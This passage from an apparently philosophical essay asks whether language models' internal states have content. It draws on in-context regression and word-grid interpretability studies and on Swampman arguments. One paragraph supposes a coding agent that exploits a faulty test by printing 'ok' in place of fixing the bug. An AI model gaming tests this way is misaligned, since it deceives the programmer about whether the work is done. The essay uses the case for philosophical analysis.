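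- Even a one-layer model doesn't always learn gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) shows that when the training data fail to meet a certain condition, training generally produces something else.
- According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it is unclear whether results about simplified models apply to standard transformers.
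- Gradient descent that starts from zero gives a slope ten times as large if every y in the prompt is ten times as large. Naim and colleagues multiplied the y values in this way, and their models' answers fell well short of the right size.

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their first results to explain only part of a complex process. The evidence is good for small models with simplified attention but much weaker for the kind of model that processes text about Maren's orrery.

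### Is anything tried and kept?

Even if a model does run gradient descent on its examples, a function of the kind that interests Coelho Mollo and Millière requires something that exists or persists because of what it did, so producing a good answer is not enough.

A single step from zero fails this test, because the head multiplies and adds numbers without ever testing whether an estimate works. Several steps come closer to passing. The first estimate, 0.99, predicts 0.99 and 1.98 for the two examples, where the prompt has 2.1 and 3.9, and the next step raises the estimate because of these errors. If gradient descent in training confers functions, it is hard to deny that this process does too, since in both cases a value is as high as it is because raising it reduced an error.

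One model might reach an estimate of 1.98 in many small steps, while another calculates it directly as 9.9 / 5. The inheritance view treats the two estimates alike, because training favoured both mechanisms for producing estimates that match the slope. If the function came only from the inner process, the first estimate would have a function and the second would have none. That would be strange, because both estimates guide the same prediction and both are wrong if the slope is really 3. The inheritance view also explains why an estimate should fit the examples. The inner process only carries out that task, and training determined what counts as an error in it.

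The same goes for the colour task. A mechanism with the function of continuing whatever scheme the examples follow would already have the adapted function of continuing the rotated colour scheme, so the prompt need not create a new norm, even though it seems to.

The clearest case of competition inside a prompt involves the model with the narrowest function. In the two-slope example, slopes 1 and 4 share a fixed total weight, so one can gain weight only if the other loses it. This is close to the competing population that Garson and Papineau's theory of selection within a lifetime requires. If a network holds both slopes and adjusts their weights like this, the slope that gains weight persists because it fits the examples better. But matching outputs can't show that a network does this. Even if it does, that slope wouldn't have a new content, because training had already stored both.

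A better candidate is a model that tests methods on part of its prompt. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can approximately carry out ridge regression in context, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* reports earlier work in which a transformer also chooses the penalty by checking each option against held-back examples. Suppose the model fits a slope to (1, 2.1) and holds back (2, 3.9). The slope is 2.1 without a penalty and 1.05 with a penalty of 1, so the predictions at x = 2 are 4.2 and 2.1. The model chooses no penalty because 4.2 is closer to 3.9.

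Here a method really is tried and kept because of its result. If a trained language model did this, the method it kept might acquire a function within the prompt. The method would also inherit a function from training, because training would have favoured the checking mechanism for keeping whichever method predicts best. Both sources give the method the same function, as with the rat that learns which things are food, so the case gives us no reason to prefer one source over the other.

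### When the results come back

In all these prompts, someone chose the example pairs before the model computed anything, and nothing the model does can change them. An agent is a model that acts through software tools and then reads the results, so its actions affect what it reads.

Connecting a model to the world doesn't by itself ground the model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, which uses a language model to break down requests like "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The model works from a prompt of fixed examples, and nobody trained it on whether the robot succeeded. They conclude that the robot's body does nothing to ground the model's states. If each failed attempt were added to the prompt as text, the model would at least have something to learn from.

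Suppose an agent has to send dates to a program that doesn't document its format. It sends "3/4/2026" and gets an error message. It sends "2026-04-03", which works, and it uses that format for the next 50 dates. The later dates copy the format of an earlier one because that format worked. The agent also tried a rival format and dropped it when it failed. This comes close to meeting Millikan's first condition, though the items have existed for only one conversation. The format may have acquired the direct function of getting dates accepted.

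The agent might just be repeating its last action, as an induction circuit would. An experimenter could test this by swapping the error and success messages while leaving both attempts in place. An agent that responds to results should then switch to the other format. If it doesn't, success does not help explain why the format persists.

Even here, the agent may also have inherited the function from training. Developers train agents on tasks where keeping what works leads to reward, so the mechanism that keeps the format presumably has the function of keeping useful methods. To separate the two sources, we need a case where the feedback favours something the mechanism wasn't selected to produce. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, but the test for the fix is faulty and passes any program that prints "ok". The agent discovers this by chance and prints "ok" from then on.

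If selection within the conversation confers functions, printing "ok" has the function of passing the test and performs it perfectly. If the only function is inherited, and training favoured the mechanism for keeping methods that solve the user's problem, printing "ok" is a failure. This is the same dispute as the one about addictive drugs, and both descriptions can be true. The first explains why the agent keeps printing "ok", and the second explains why the programmer is right to call it a mistake. The mechanism's inherited function depends on how the developers gave rewards. If their tests had the same fault, training may have favoured passing tests by any means, and the agent would be doing what it was selected to do.

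## Words placed on a hidden grid: a structured representation that may not be used

In the regression prompts, a model could reuse one internal code for slopes, because a slope of 2 means the same thing in every prompt. But a prompt can give familiar words an arrangement that exists nowhere else. If "apple" is next to "bird" in one prompt and next to "rock" in another, nothing the model learned about apples during training determines where its state for "apple" should lie. The prompt seems to set the mapping rule itself, which makes this the hardest case for inherited functions. The model may also form a representation of the arrangement and then not use it.

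### Sixteen words and a random walk

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program moved from word to word, choosing a random neighbour each time, and listed every word it reached. They then gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, without mentioning the grid, and had it predict the next word. Any neighbour of the last word counted as correct.

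For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the model's internal states at the word's occurrences within the most recent 50 positions. They plotted the 16 averages along the first two principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. In a late layer, once the list was long enough, the plot looked like the grid, with each word in its place. They found the same result for words on a ring and on a hexagonal lattice, and in several other models.

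They also put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The prompt added this ring in the third and fourth components, while the first two still showed the ordinary circle from Monday to Sunday.

The directions that carry the new arrangement vary between prompts. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) repeated the experiment ten times with the same words in the same places, and the two main directions were very similar each time. When the same words were given new places, the directions were barely aligned. So Llama seems to have no fixed direction that means "further right on the grid".

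The rule that words with similar states are neighbours could still hold in every prompt, so distance would keep its meaning even though the directions changed. The grid would then be another new value under an old rule, like Maren's ownership of the orrery. But on Millikan's account, some consumer must also have succeeded in the past because the rule held.

### Measuring how well the states match the grid

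Park and colleagues measured the match with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the averaged state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. The sum counts each connection twice, once in each direction.

Take four words at the corners of a square, so that the connections are apple–bird, bird–milk, milk–sand and sand–apple. Suppose their states are just pairs of numbers:

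| Word | Matching arrangement | "Bird" and "milk" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| bird | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| milk | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| sand | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the matching arrangement, every connection has a squared distance of 1, so E = 2 × 4 = 8. After the swap, two connections run along diagonals and have a squared distance of 2, so E = 2 × (2 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 12.

The energy would be zero if all four states were identical, even though such states would carry no information. Researchers therefore often divide the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words. That sum is 16 in both arrangements, which gives normalised energies of 0.5 and 0.75. If the states were unrelated to the square, with all six distances equal, the normalised energy would be 4/6, or about 0.67.

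In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues took this to suggest that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. The order of events is weak evidence for this, since one event can regularly precede another without causing it, as a falling barometer precedes rain.

They also considered whether the model was just copying. If a copying mechanism needs a word to have appeared once, and the text draws its words at random from a set of n, the chance that the word has appeared after l draws is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ. With 25 words and 50 draws, that is about 87%. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, which didn't match this curve or the one for a mechanism that needs two appearances. But this only rules out a mechanism that works perfectly after a fixed number of appearances, and a real circuit might improve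 gradually as pairs recur.

For their most direct evidence, Park and colleagues changed the first two components of the last word's state to match those of a different word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. They call the method rudimentary and conclude only that the components have some causal role. The same components may help to identify the current word, so the change could have made the model look up the other word's neighbours in the list, without using any map.

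### Copying, with a grid as a side effect

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a post in the ICLR conference's blog track, gives a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so an induction circuit, which repeats whatever followed the current word last time, always gives a valid answer.

Arditi tested this on Llama by setting the outputs of selected attention heads to zero. Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to valid next words.

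| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 40% |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | just under 60% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 30% |
| 32 random other heads | 85% |

Without the induction heads, accuracy still improved as the text got longer, but without the previous-token heads it levelled off. The plot still looked like a grid after Arditi removed 32 induction heads, but not after the removal of 32 previous-token heads. So the model can lose more than half its accuracy while the plot still looks like a grid.

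Previous-token heads could produce a grid because they add information about the previous word to each word's state, and in this text the previous word is always a neighbour. Over many occurrences, a word's average state comes to contain some information about each of its neighbours. Arditi built a toy model of this process with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The vectors formed a shapeless cloud when plotted. Arditi then added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, and after this single step the plot showed a clear grid.

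The four-word square shows why this works. Let the words start with vectors a, b, m and s, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that every pair has a squared distance of 2. After mixing, the vectors for three of the words are:

apple = a + ½(b + s)

bird = b + ½(a + m)

milk = m + ½(b + s)

The difference between "apple" and "bird" is now ½(a − b + s − m), with a squared length of 1. The difference between "apple" and "milk" is a − m, and its squared length is still 2. All four sides now have a squared length of 1 and both diagonals have a squared length of 2, so the four vectors form an exact square. The normalised energy has fallen from 0.67 to 0.5, the value for the matching arrangement above. No step in this calculation uses the square to predict a word or for anything else.

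Individual states in Llama fit this explanation. When "math" came just after "plane", its state tended to lie between the averages for the two words. This also makes it unclear where the map would be, since the plotted grid consists of averages that the researchers calculated, and a single state may contain little more than a word and its predecessor. An attention head could calculate a similar average because it combines values from many positions, but someone would have to find one that does.

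Arditi acknowledges several gaps. Real previous-token heads pass on a reduced and transformed version of the earlier state, and many layers then change it further. The study also covers only one grid, on a task that copying can solve. The grid's late appearance in the text is the hardest fact to explain, because previous-token heads work from the start. Larger samples can't explain the delay in Park and colleagues' plots, which average over the latest 50 positions regardless of text length. Arditi suggests that a theory in which mixing continues across both the text and the layers may account for the delay.

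### Does anything use the grid to predict the next word?

Three dimensions of Llama's activations captured most of the grid across ten runs. When Ransome removed them, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. Removing 32 copying heads instead lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid's dimensions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how these heads help the model.

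But if the grid consists of marks that record preceding words, deleting its directions will also damage those marks. The induction heads depend on the marks, so accuracy would fall even if no part of the model used the distances between words. Ransome's result shows that something in those directions affects accuracy, but it could be either the map or the marks.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to distinguish copying from knowledge of the whole structure. They gave Llama texts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. When the grid and ring shared the same 16 words in equal proportions, both shapes appeared in the activations, in perpendicular directions. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend.

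They also took pairs of texts that ended in the same word, one from a grid and one from a ring, and copied the final state from one run into the other. In layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99% of the preference for one graph's neighbours over the other's. The model even favoured neighbours whose connection to the final word had never occurred in the receiving text, but those connections could have occurred in the other text, which was 1,400 words long. By layer 30, the copied state may have contained answers that an induction circuit had already found in that text. Adding a general "grid minus ring" direction avoids this problem, and it moved predictions up to 45% of the way towards the grid. But it was much less effective at shifting predictions about particular unseen connections. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and knowledge of the structure work together. This is possible,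 but their evidence for knowledge of the structure is weaker than their evidence for copying.

A different design comes closer to ruling out plain copying. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the walk moves between 16 hidden places, and each place shows one of its own four words at random. After a long text, the model scored words from neighbouring places higher than other words, even when the two words had never followed each other. A circuit that only repeats exact pairs couldn't do this.

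Some induction heads, however, also match tokens that are only similar. Words from the same hidden place have the same neighbours, so mixing should make their states alike, and a head that matches similar states could then use what followed one word to predict what follows another. If the model works this way, it uses the similarity between states to make its predictions, and the geometry that looks like a side effect in Park and colleagues' task would be part of the mechanism here. This is only a guess, but experimenters could test it by making the states of two such words less similar and checking whether the predictions for unseen pairs get worse.

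### Questions that copying can't answer

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use the grid for anything else. They call a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it doesn't. It is flexibly deployable if it also does so in contexts other than the one that produced it. The same representation can therefore be deployable for one question and inert for another.

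They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The words lay on a grid or along a line, with 16 or 25 places.

The first test delayed the prediction. In one version, the walk was part of the model's reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so formatting tokens and the opening of an answer came between the last word and the prediction. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first version but did poorly in the second, even with texts of 1,500 words. The geometry was about equally good in both, perhaps slightly better in the second. We should expect this if the models mostly copy, because after the delay the current token is no longer a word from the walk, so induction heads can't look up what followed it there.

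The second test, called adaptive world modelling, needs the layout itself. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule that takes each word to the word a fixed number of steps away in one direction, then asks about a new word. If a column of the grid reads "apple, house, box, rock", the rule "two steps down" takes "apple" to "box", even though these two words are never next to each other in the walk.

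The four models did badly overall. Their best grid results, about 40%, were on the 16-word grid with the one-step and two-step rules. Guessing at random among the neighbours in the walk would give 33% for the one-step rule. When Lepori and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of every word, some scored over 75% on the same 16-word tasks, so working out the rule from the examples wasn't the models' main difficulty. The states of the same words also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk, which suggests the models didn't carry the layout over to the part of the prompt where they needed it.

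Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When given explicit coordinates, both Gemini models were almost perfect. When the researchers asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size, even though any such mention counted as correct. So the reasoning models may have failed because they hadn't fully worked out the layout, rather than because they didn't use a complete map they had. Nobody outside the companies could inspect the models' activations to find out. All these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the results don't show a limit on what language models can do.

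### Demonstrations from other grids

A newer study, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026), got models to use the layout more by changing only the prompt. The prompt had up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, with words in new places, and its own examples of the two-step rule, so the answers in the demonstrations didn't reveal the answer to the question.

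Adding demonstrations raised accuracy in all three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 that they tested, on each of five kinds of graph, though the gains levelled off as they added more. Across the study, demonstrations helped nine models from seven families, including Gemma 4. Demonstrations helped even when their graphs had a different shape from the one in the question. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three demonstrations and kept every word in the same place.

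A linear probe identified which words were neighbours equally well with any number of demonstrations, and the normalised energy hardly changed, so the demonstrations didn't improve the map. They moved it to different directions in the activations, and a probe trained on prompts with many demonstrations failed on prompts with none. They also made the model attend more to the walk, relative to the examples of the rule, just before it answered.

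To test whether the model used the map, Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions from which the probe could read it, retrained the probe and repeated the process 20 times. They compared this with removing the same amount of activity in random directions. The two kinds of removal differed more in how far they lowered the right answer's probability when the prompt included demonstrations than when it didn't. This is good evidence that the same kind of information can affect the answer in one prompt and have almost no effect in another.

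The removal may also damage the marks that record preceding words, as in Ransome's experiment. That matters less here, because a model can't answer the question from the marks alone. It could find words two steps away by looking up neighbours twice, but it would still have to choose the right direction. Matsutani and colleagues point out that the models use the map only partially, and that demonstrations also help in other ways, for instance by teaching the model to rule out some candidates.

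### A subspace that answers do depend on

Other evidence suggests that models rely heavily on structure they form from a prompt. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the matching words, as in a reverse dictionary. Each prompt began with example descriptions paired with their words. Llama-3.1-70B was right 75% of the time after one example and 88% after 24.

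From the middle layers onwards, the states from which the model produced its answers varied within a shared set of directions, which Xu and colleagues call a conceptual subspace. They tested its role in several ways, with 24 examples in the prompt:

- They spoiled part of the prompt, then restored only the subspace's part of the state from an unspoiled run. At the best layers, this recovered 91% of the loss when they had spoiled the example descriptions, 88% when they had spoiled the example words, and 98% when they had spoiled the description in the question. (They measured the loss in the logarithm of the right word's probability.)
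- Removing the subspace at the most sensitive layers reduced the right word's probability to less than 37% of its previous value. Performance didn't collapse entirely, so the model probably has other routes to the answer.
- Keeping only the subspace preserved almost all of the model's performance, except in the last layers.
- They took the difference between the states for two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit another set, and added it there. This shifted the answer from one concept to the other.

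These results don't contradict those of Lepori and colleagues, because the tasks differ in relevant ways. Xu and colleagues looked at the state that the answer comes from, so it would be surprising if its main directions played no part, whereas the grid is in the states of earlier words and the model has to retrieve it. Llama also learned about needles and thread in training, and ordinary text often describes a thing and then names it, but the relations between words on the grid exist only in the prompt.

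Another difference is that the examples in the dictionary task show the operation that the question requires. A walk shows only which words are neighbours, so the model cannot tell from it that a question about directions will follow. Matsutani and colleagues' demonstrations supply this information, and the model then uses the map more.

Xu and colleagues' case is easier for the theory of inherited functions to explain. The examples refine a way of linking descriptions to things that training had already favoured, so the state for a new description can be a new value produced by an existing rule.

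### Filling in the schema

The states in the grid task might represent the immediate past, since each state marks which word came just before, or they might represent the layout as a whole.

| Entry | Marks for preceding words | A map of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Previous-token heads | The same heads, perhaps with later layers |
| Required relation | The mark corresponds to the word just before | Distances between states correspond to distances on the grid |
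| Adaptor | The word that came before in this text | The layout behind this walk |
| Range of admissible adaptors | Any pair of words | Unknown |
| Consumer | Induction heads | None clearly identified without demonstrations |
| Further effect | Words that followed before become more probable | Answers that depend on the layout become more probable, if anything uses the map |

The marks are the same kind as the one at "Tolvick", so their entries are easy to fill in. The map is more doubtful because there is so little evidence that it has a consumer. Even Matsutani and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which later components use the map.

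Whether the map has content also determines whether it can be wrong. Park and colleagues found that the plotted grid was too wide in the middle and too narrow at the edges, because the walk visits the middle more often. If the model has a map whose function is to match the layout, this is a distortion, though perhaps no worse than the imprecision of a bee's dance. If the grid is only a pattern left by mixing, the uneven spacing isn't an error, because the grid has no function of matching the layout.

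### By-product or unperformed function?

There are three ways to describe the grid when the model fails the two-step test.

The model's map of the grid may be a by-product. Training favoured previous-token heads because their output helps induction heads predict text, and this produces the map whenever the text is a random walk on the grid. Similarly, doctors can learn a lot from the sound of a heartbeat, but hearts didn't evolve because they make that sound. On this view, the map has no function, so its lack of effect on the two-step answer isn't a failure.

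Or the grid may have a derived function that it isn't performing. Suppose that during training the model often read about towns, families or other structures and then had to answer questions that depended on the layout. Training might then have favoured a mechanism for recording layouts so that later components could use them. In the two-step test, this mechanism would record the layout, but the usual consumer wouldn't use the record. The grid would still have the function of guiding answers, as a correct bee dance has its function even if no other bee follows it, and its content would be the layout.

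The grid may also have a function in one task while going unused in another. Perhaps its function is to help predict the next word during the walk, by allowing what followed one word to carry over to similar words. It would then have no function in the two-step test, and failing to use it there would not make it malfunctional, just as a screwdriver doesn't malfunction when nobody can use it to saw wood. On this view, the similarity between two words' states could represent that the words have similar neighbours, without representing which word lies two steps below which.

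In Park and colleagues' original task, the most plausible view currently seems to be that the map is a by-product, though the marks that make it up have a function. Copying explains most of the accuracy and mixing explains most of the geometry, but it is still unclear why the grid appears late. The hidden-place experiment somewhat supports the idea that similarity has a function in prediction. The view that the map has a function it doesn't perform is the hardest of the three to support, because it requires a history in which layouts helped with later questions, and none of these studies examined how training produced the mechanism.

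### What would settle it

Experimenters could try to change the distances between words while leaving the marks intact. During a walk, they might make "apple" and "rock" more similar without changing the information about preceding words that is available to the induction heads. Separating the two would be difficult because the distances may consist largely of the marks, but experimenters could check that the induction heads still attended to the right positions. If the next-word predictions stayed the same, the grid would probably have no function in that task.

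That experiment concerns current use, but a function also depends on why the mechanism exists. Researchers could train small models on two kinds of text, one where remembering which word followed which is enough and one where later questions depend on the layout. If both models formed equally clear grids, the grid wouldn't owe its existence to the usefulness of the layout. Suppose instead that the second model's grid was clearer, and that dividing up the training signal, as Rofin and colleagues did for Othello, showed that the later questions were responsible. The grid would much more plausibly have the function of guiding answers to those questions. The researchers could then give this model a test like Lepori and colleagues' to see whether its usual consumer failed to respond.

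For an existing language model, a useful first step would be to look for consumers in more ordinary prompts, such as directions through an invented town. If the same components produced a layout there, and editing it changed the answers as expected, the grid of unrelated words might be an unusual product of a mechanism that normally makes useful maps. Without such cases, it is hard to say what the mechanism would have been selected for.

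Decoding the grid can't replace these experiments, because anyone can decode a grid from Arditi's random vectors after a single step of addition, and those vectors have no consumer and no history of selection.

Current use isn't enough to establish a function either. Matsutani and colleagues' demonstrations may have activated a consumer that training favoured for using maps, or they may have led the model to use a by-product, as the doctor uses the sound of the heart. Removing the map would make the answers worse in both cases. A lack of use also doesn't show that a function is missing, as Joe's damaged pineal gland illustrates.

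## The untrained copy and the repurposed model: content without the right history

The grid of words was hard to judge because nobody knows how training produced it or what the model normally uses it for. We can see how much history matters more easily when we know both the history and the use, and they don't match. In the first case below, a network works exactly like a trained model but nobody trained it. In the second, people use a trained model for something other than what it was trained to do. Both cases use the example of the record a model forms when it reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." and gives Bob and Rome matching tags.

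### A network that nobody trained

Suppose a faulty disk fills up with random bits that happen to match the weights of a trained model. This won't really happen, because a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, so the chance of a match is one in 2 to the power of 128 billion. But the match has to be a coincidence, since an ordinary copy of the file would exist because of what the original did, and so would share its history.

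The best-known case of this kind is in the philosopher Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into his physical replica. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson denies that the replica has any thoughts. It can't recognise Davidson's friends because it has never met them, and it means nothing by the sound "house" because it never learned the word.

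Millikan had accepted a similar conclusion in 1984, and *On Swampkinds* quotes her passage alongside Davidson's. She imagined stray molecules forming an exact double of the reader, and held that the double would have no ideas, beliefs or hopes. Davidson's reason was that his replica hadn't met or learned anything, whereas Millikan's was that her double had the wrong evolutionary history.

On her account, the accidental network is in the same position. Its tagging components have no function, so the tags they produce inherit none. The tags also have no mapping rule, because the components that match them have no past successes for a rule to explain. The network answers "Rome", but nothing inside it represents where Bob lives. If it gave Bob the wrong tag and answered "Paris", it wouldn't be misrepresenting anything.

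### Two networks, one set of experiments

An interpretability researcher would find the two networks identical inside. A probe that read Bob's city from one would read it from the other, and swapping the tags would have the same effect in both. If the trained model output "Rome" because its record places Bob there, it seems arbitrary to reject the same explanation for the accidental copy.

Someone who thinks content depends on history can reply that these experiments only test how a network works now. A perfect forgery of a banknote also passes every test a shop can run. Landau and Keren (2026) make a related point about real models in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Models' internal states reportedly become more alike as the models grow. This similarity may show that two models organise information in the same way, but it doesn't settle what either represents.

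Shopkeepers have a reason to care where a banknote came from, but the researcher may wonder why a network's origin matters. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) sets out the usual answer. Suppose Lalor has a heart attack just as an exact duplicate of him appears. Both clutch their chests, but only Lalor has something wrong with him, because selection favoured hearts like his for pumping blood. Nothing about the duplicate determines what the organ in its chest should do. We could judge it by human standards, but we could equally invent a species for which a blocked artery is healthy. Similarly, nothing in the accidental network makes one pairing of tags correct and another a mistake.

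History also explains why the tags match. In the trained model they match because matching lowered the loss, while in the accidental network they match by coincidence. A researcher who only wants to predict the next answer can ignore this difference.

David Papineau has another reply, summarised in the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. Teleosemantics is meant to be a discovery about the actual world, like the discovery that water is H₂O, which isn't refuted by an imaginary liquid that behaves like water. This reply seems reasonable for a whole network that arises by chance, but smaller versions of the case might be real. A network's random starting weights could include an attention head that weakly attends to the previous word, and this head would do what trained ones do without any history of success.

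### How soon could it acquire content?

Davidson adds in a footnote that an accidentally created thing could think, and that the Swampman just needs time to acquire the right causal history. According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea holds that the replica's states gain content once it has learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. Lalor thinks a single act may be enough. Suppose Lalor is about to shoo a fly when a Swampman copy of him appears. Both start to wave a hand, and the copy keeps waving only because there is a fly near him too. Lalor argues that the states controlling the copy's hand are by then about the fly.

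Lalor reads Millikan and Neander as holding the stricter view that learning can't begin without basic capacities that evolved. That view is hard to reconcile with the idea that training gives functions to language models. Every model starts with random weights, which have no more history than the accidental network's weights. If gradient descent can give functions to the parts that develop from those random weights, it should be able to do the same for the accidental network.

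Further training would change almost nothing, however, because the network already predicts text well. Lalor discusses a similar worry about the descendants of swamp creatures, which selection would favour as complete packages without improving any part of them. He replies that this is unusual but genuine selection, since the second generation exists only because the first one's states matched its surroundings so well. Further training would likewise keep the tagging components as they are because they work. On a theory like Shea's, where functions come from stabilisation, that should be enough to give the components functions.

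Just running the network wouldn't have this effect, because answering prompts leaves the weights unchanged. Its thousandth record of where someone lives would have no more history behind it than its first, unless somebody had kept the weights because they produced good answers.

### Present roles

On Robert Cummins's 1975 account, a component's function is whatever it does that helps explain some capacity of the whole system, regardless of the component's history. The tagging components help explain how a network answers questions about people and cities, so on this account they have the same function in both networks. Researchers test for roughly this kind of function when they disable a component and see which ability suffers.

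Someone could extend this to content by keeping Millikan's producers and consumers but dropping her requirement of a history, as a comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests. The post had worried that, without history, we would have to say that gas particles that happen to spell "1+1=2" mean something. The commenter replies that no mechanism in the gas produces or uses the pattern, whereas the Swampman has all the mechanisms we have. The accidental network likewise has all the mechanisms of the trained network it copies.

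The main problem for accounts without history is error. Millikan objects that they can't deal properly with items that are unable to perform their functions. A blocked heart doesn't help to explain how blood circulates, so on these accounts it is unclear why it should still have the function of pumping blood.

The most promising answer for a network treats an error as a departure from what its mechanisms usually do. The tagging components work on many prompts and almost always produce the right match when there are two people, so a wrong match could count as an error. But this standard depends on which prompts the network receives. If it only ever read lists of 20 people, wrong matches in the middle of the list might be usual, and they would still be wrong. The standard also depends on which capacity we choose to explain. A network can both answer questions about Bob and confuse him with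 Alice, and Cummins's account explains either capacity equally well.

### Correspondence between states and the world

Other philosophers start from resemblance. In a structural correspondence, internal states map to outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Rats, for example, have place cells, neurons that each become active at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and several models of route-planning suggest that rats use these links to find the shortest path.

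Iwan Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a structural correspondence isn't enough for content, because such correspondences are everywhere. Distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids, but the frog wouldn't represent the asteroids.

A correspondence alone doesn't determine what the states in Bob's record represent. Suppose Bob lives in Rome and Alice in Paris, the internal relation is having matching tags, and the outside relation is living in a city. The obvious assignment links the state at "Bob" to Bob and the state at "Rome" to Rome. But linking those two states to Alice and Paris, and the other two to Bob and Rome, preserves the pairings just as well. With n people in n different cities there are n! such assignments, which for 20 people is about 2.4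 × 10¹⁸. If the model wrongly matched Bob with Paris and Alice with Rome, there would still be n! assignments that preserve the pairings. So without some further condition, a record that gives everyone a different city could never be wrong.

Williams also requires the model to exploit the correspondence. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and the model's success at its tasks must depend on how well that relation mirrors the outside one. Swapping the tags changes the model's answers, which shows that the model is sensitive to the tags. Whether the tags help it succeed depends on what its task is.

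To illustrate this, Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. He argues that pre-training gives a model only the prediction task, while post-training can also give it the task of naming the capital. He also suggests an experiment to find out which correspondence a model exploits. Researchers could adjust its states to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the pairs of words that most often occur together, and see which helps more. For Bob, they could use a text that places him in Rome but keeps mentioning his love of Paris.

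On this version of the theory, the accidental network has no task because nobody trained it. Its tags may correspond to where people live, but without a task, the network has no success for that correspondence to explain. The theory can drop the requirement of a training history only if something else gives the network a task.

### Words that already have meanings

Grindrod looks for meaning in the words a model produces rather than in its internal states. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand hasn't used the sentence, but a model's words belong to an existing language and can have their usual meanings even if the model has no thoughts.

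Grindrod develops this using two theories. On Gareth Evans's theory of names, some people know the bearer of a name and keep the practice of using it going, while others merely pick the name up from them. A model can only pick names up, which doesn't take much knowledge. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* repeats Saul Kripke's point that a person can refer to Einstein even if all they believe about him is, falsely, that he invented the atomic bomb.

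The other theory is Millikan's. In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, she compares the way forms of speech keep their functions to natural selection. Indicative sentences, for instance, have roughly the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. "Rome" therefore gets its meaning from the history of English and doesn't need a separate history inside each model.

The accidental network was never trained on any English, so it seems more like the ant. But when it answers "Rome", it copies the word from a prompt that a person wrote. A photocopied letter still means what the original meant, so perhaps this answer does too. If someone asked which country Bob lives in, the answer "Italy" would not be copied from the prompt, so it would have no such link to anyone's use of the word.

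The tags behind the answer still have no content on this approach. We could give them content by adding that a state has the same meaning as the words it leads to. But then a record that had no effect on the answer would have no content, so we could no longer say that a model had correctly recorded Bob's city and then ignored the record.

### Functions from deployment

In a more recent paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Williams proposes that functions in AI systems come from what people use those systems for. (Etiological functions depend on causal history, and metasemantics studies what gives things their meanings.) He presented the paper in Utrecht on 2 July 2026, according to the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Only an extended abstract seems to be public, and the directory PhilPeople listed no full version in June 2026.

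Williams defines deployment functions at two levels:

1. A system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

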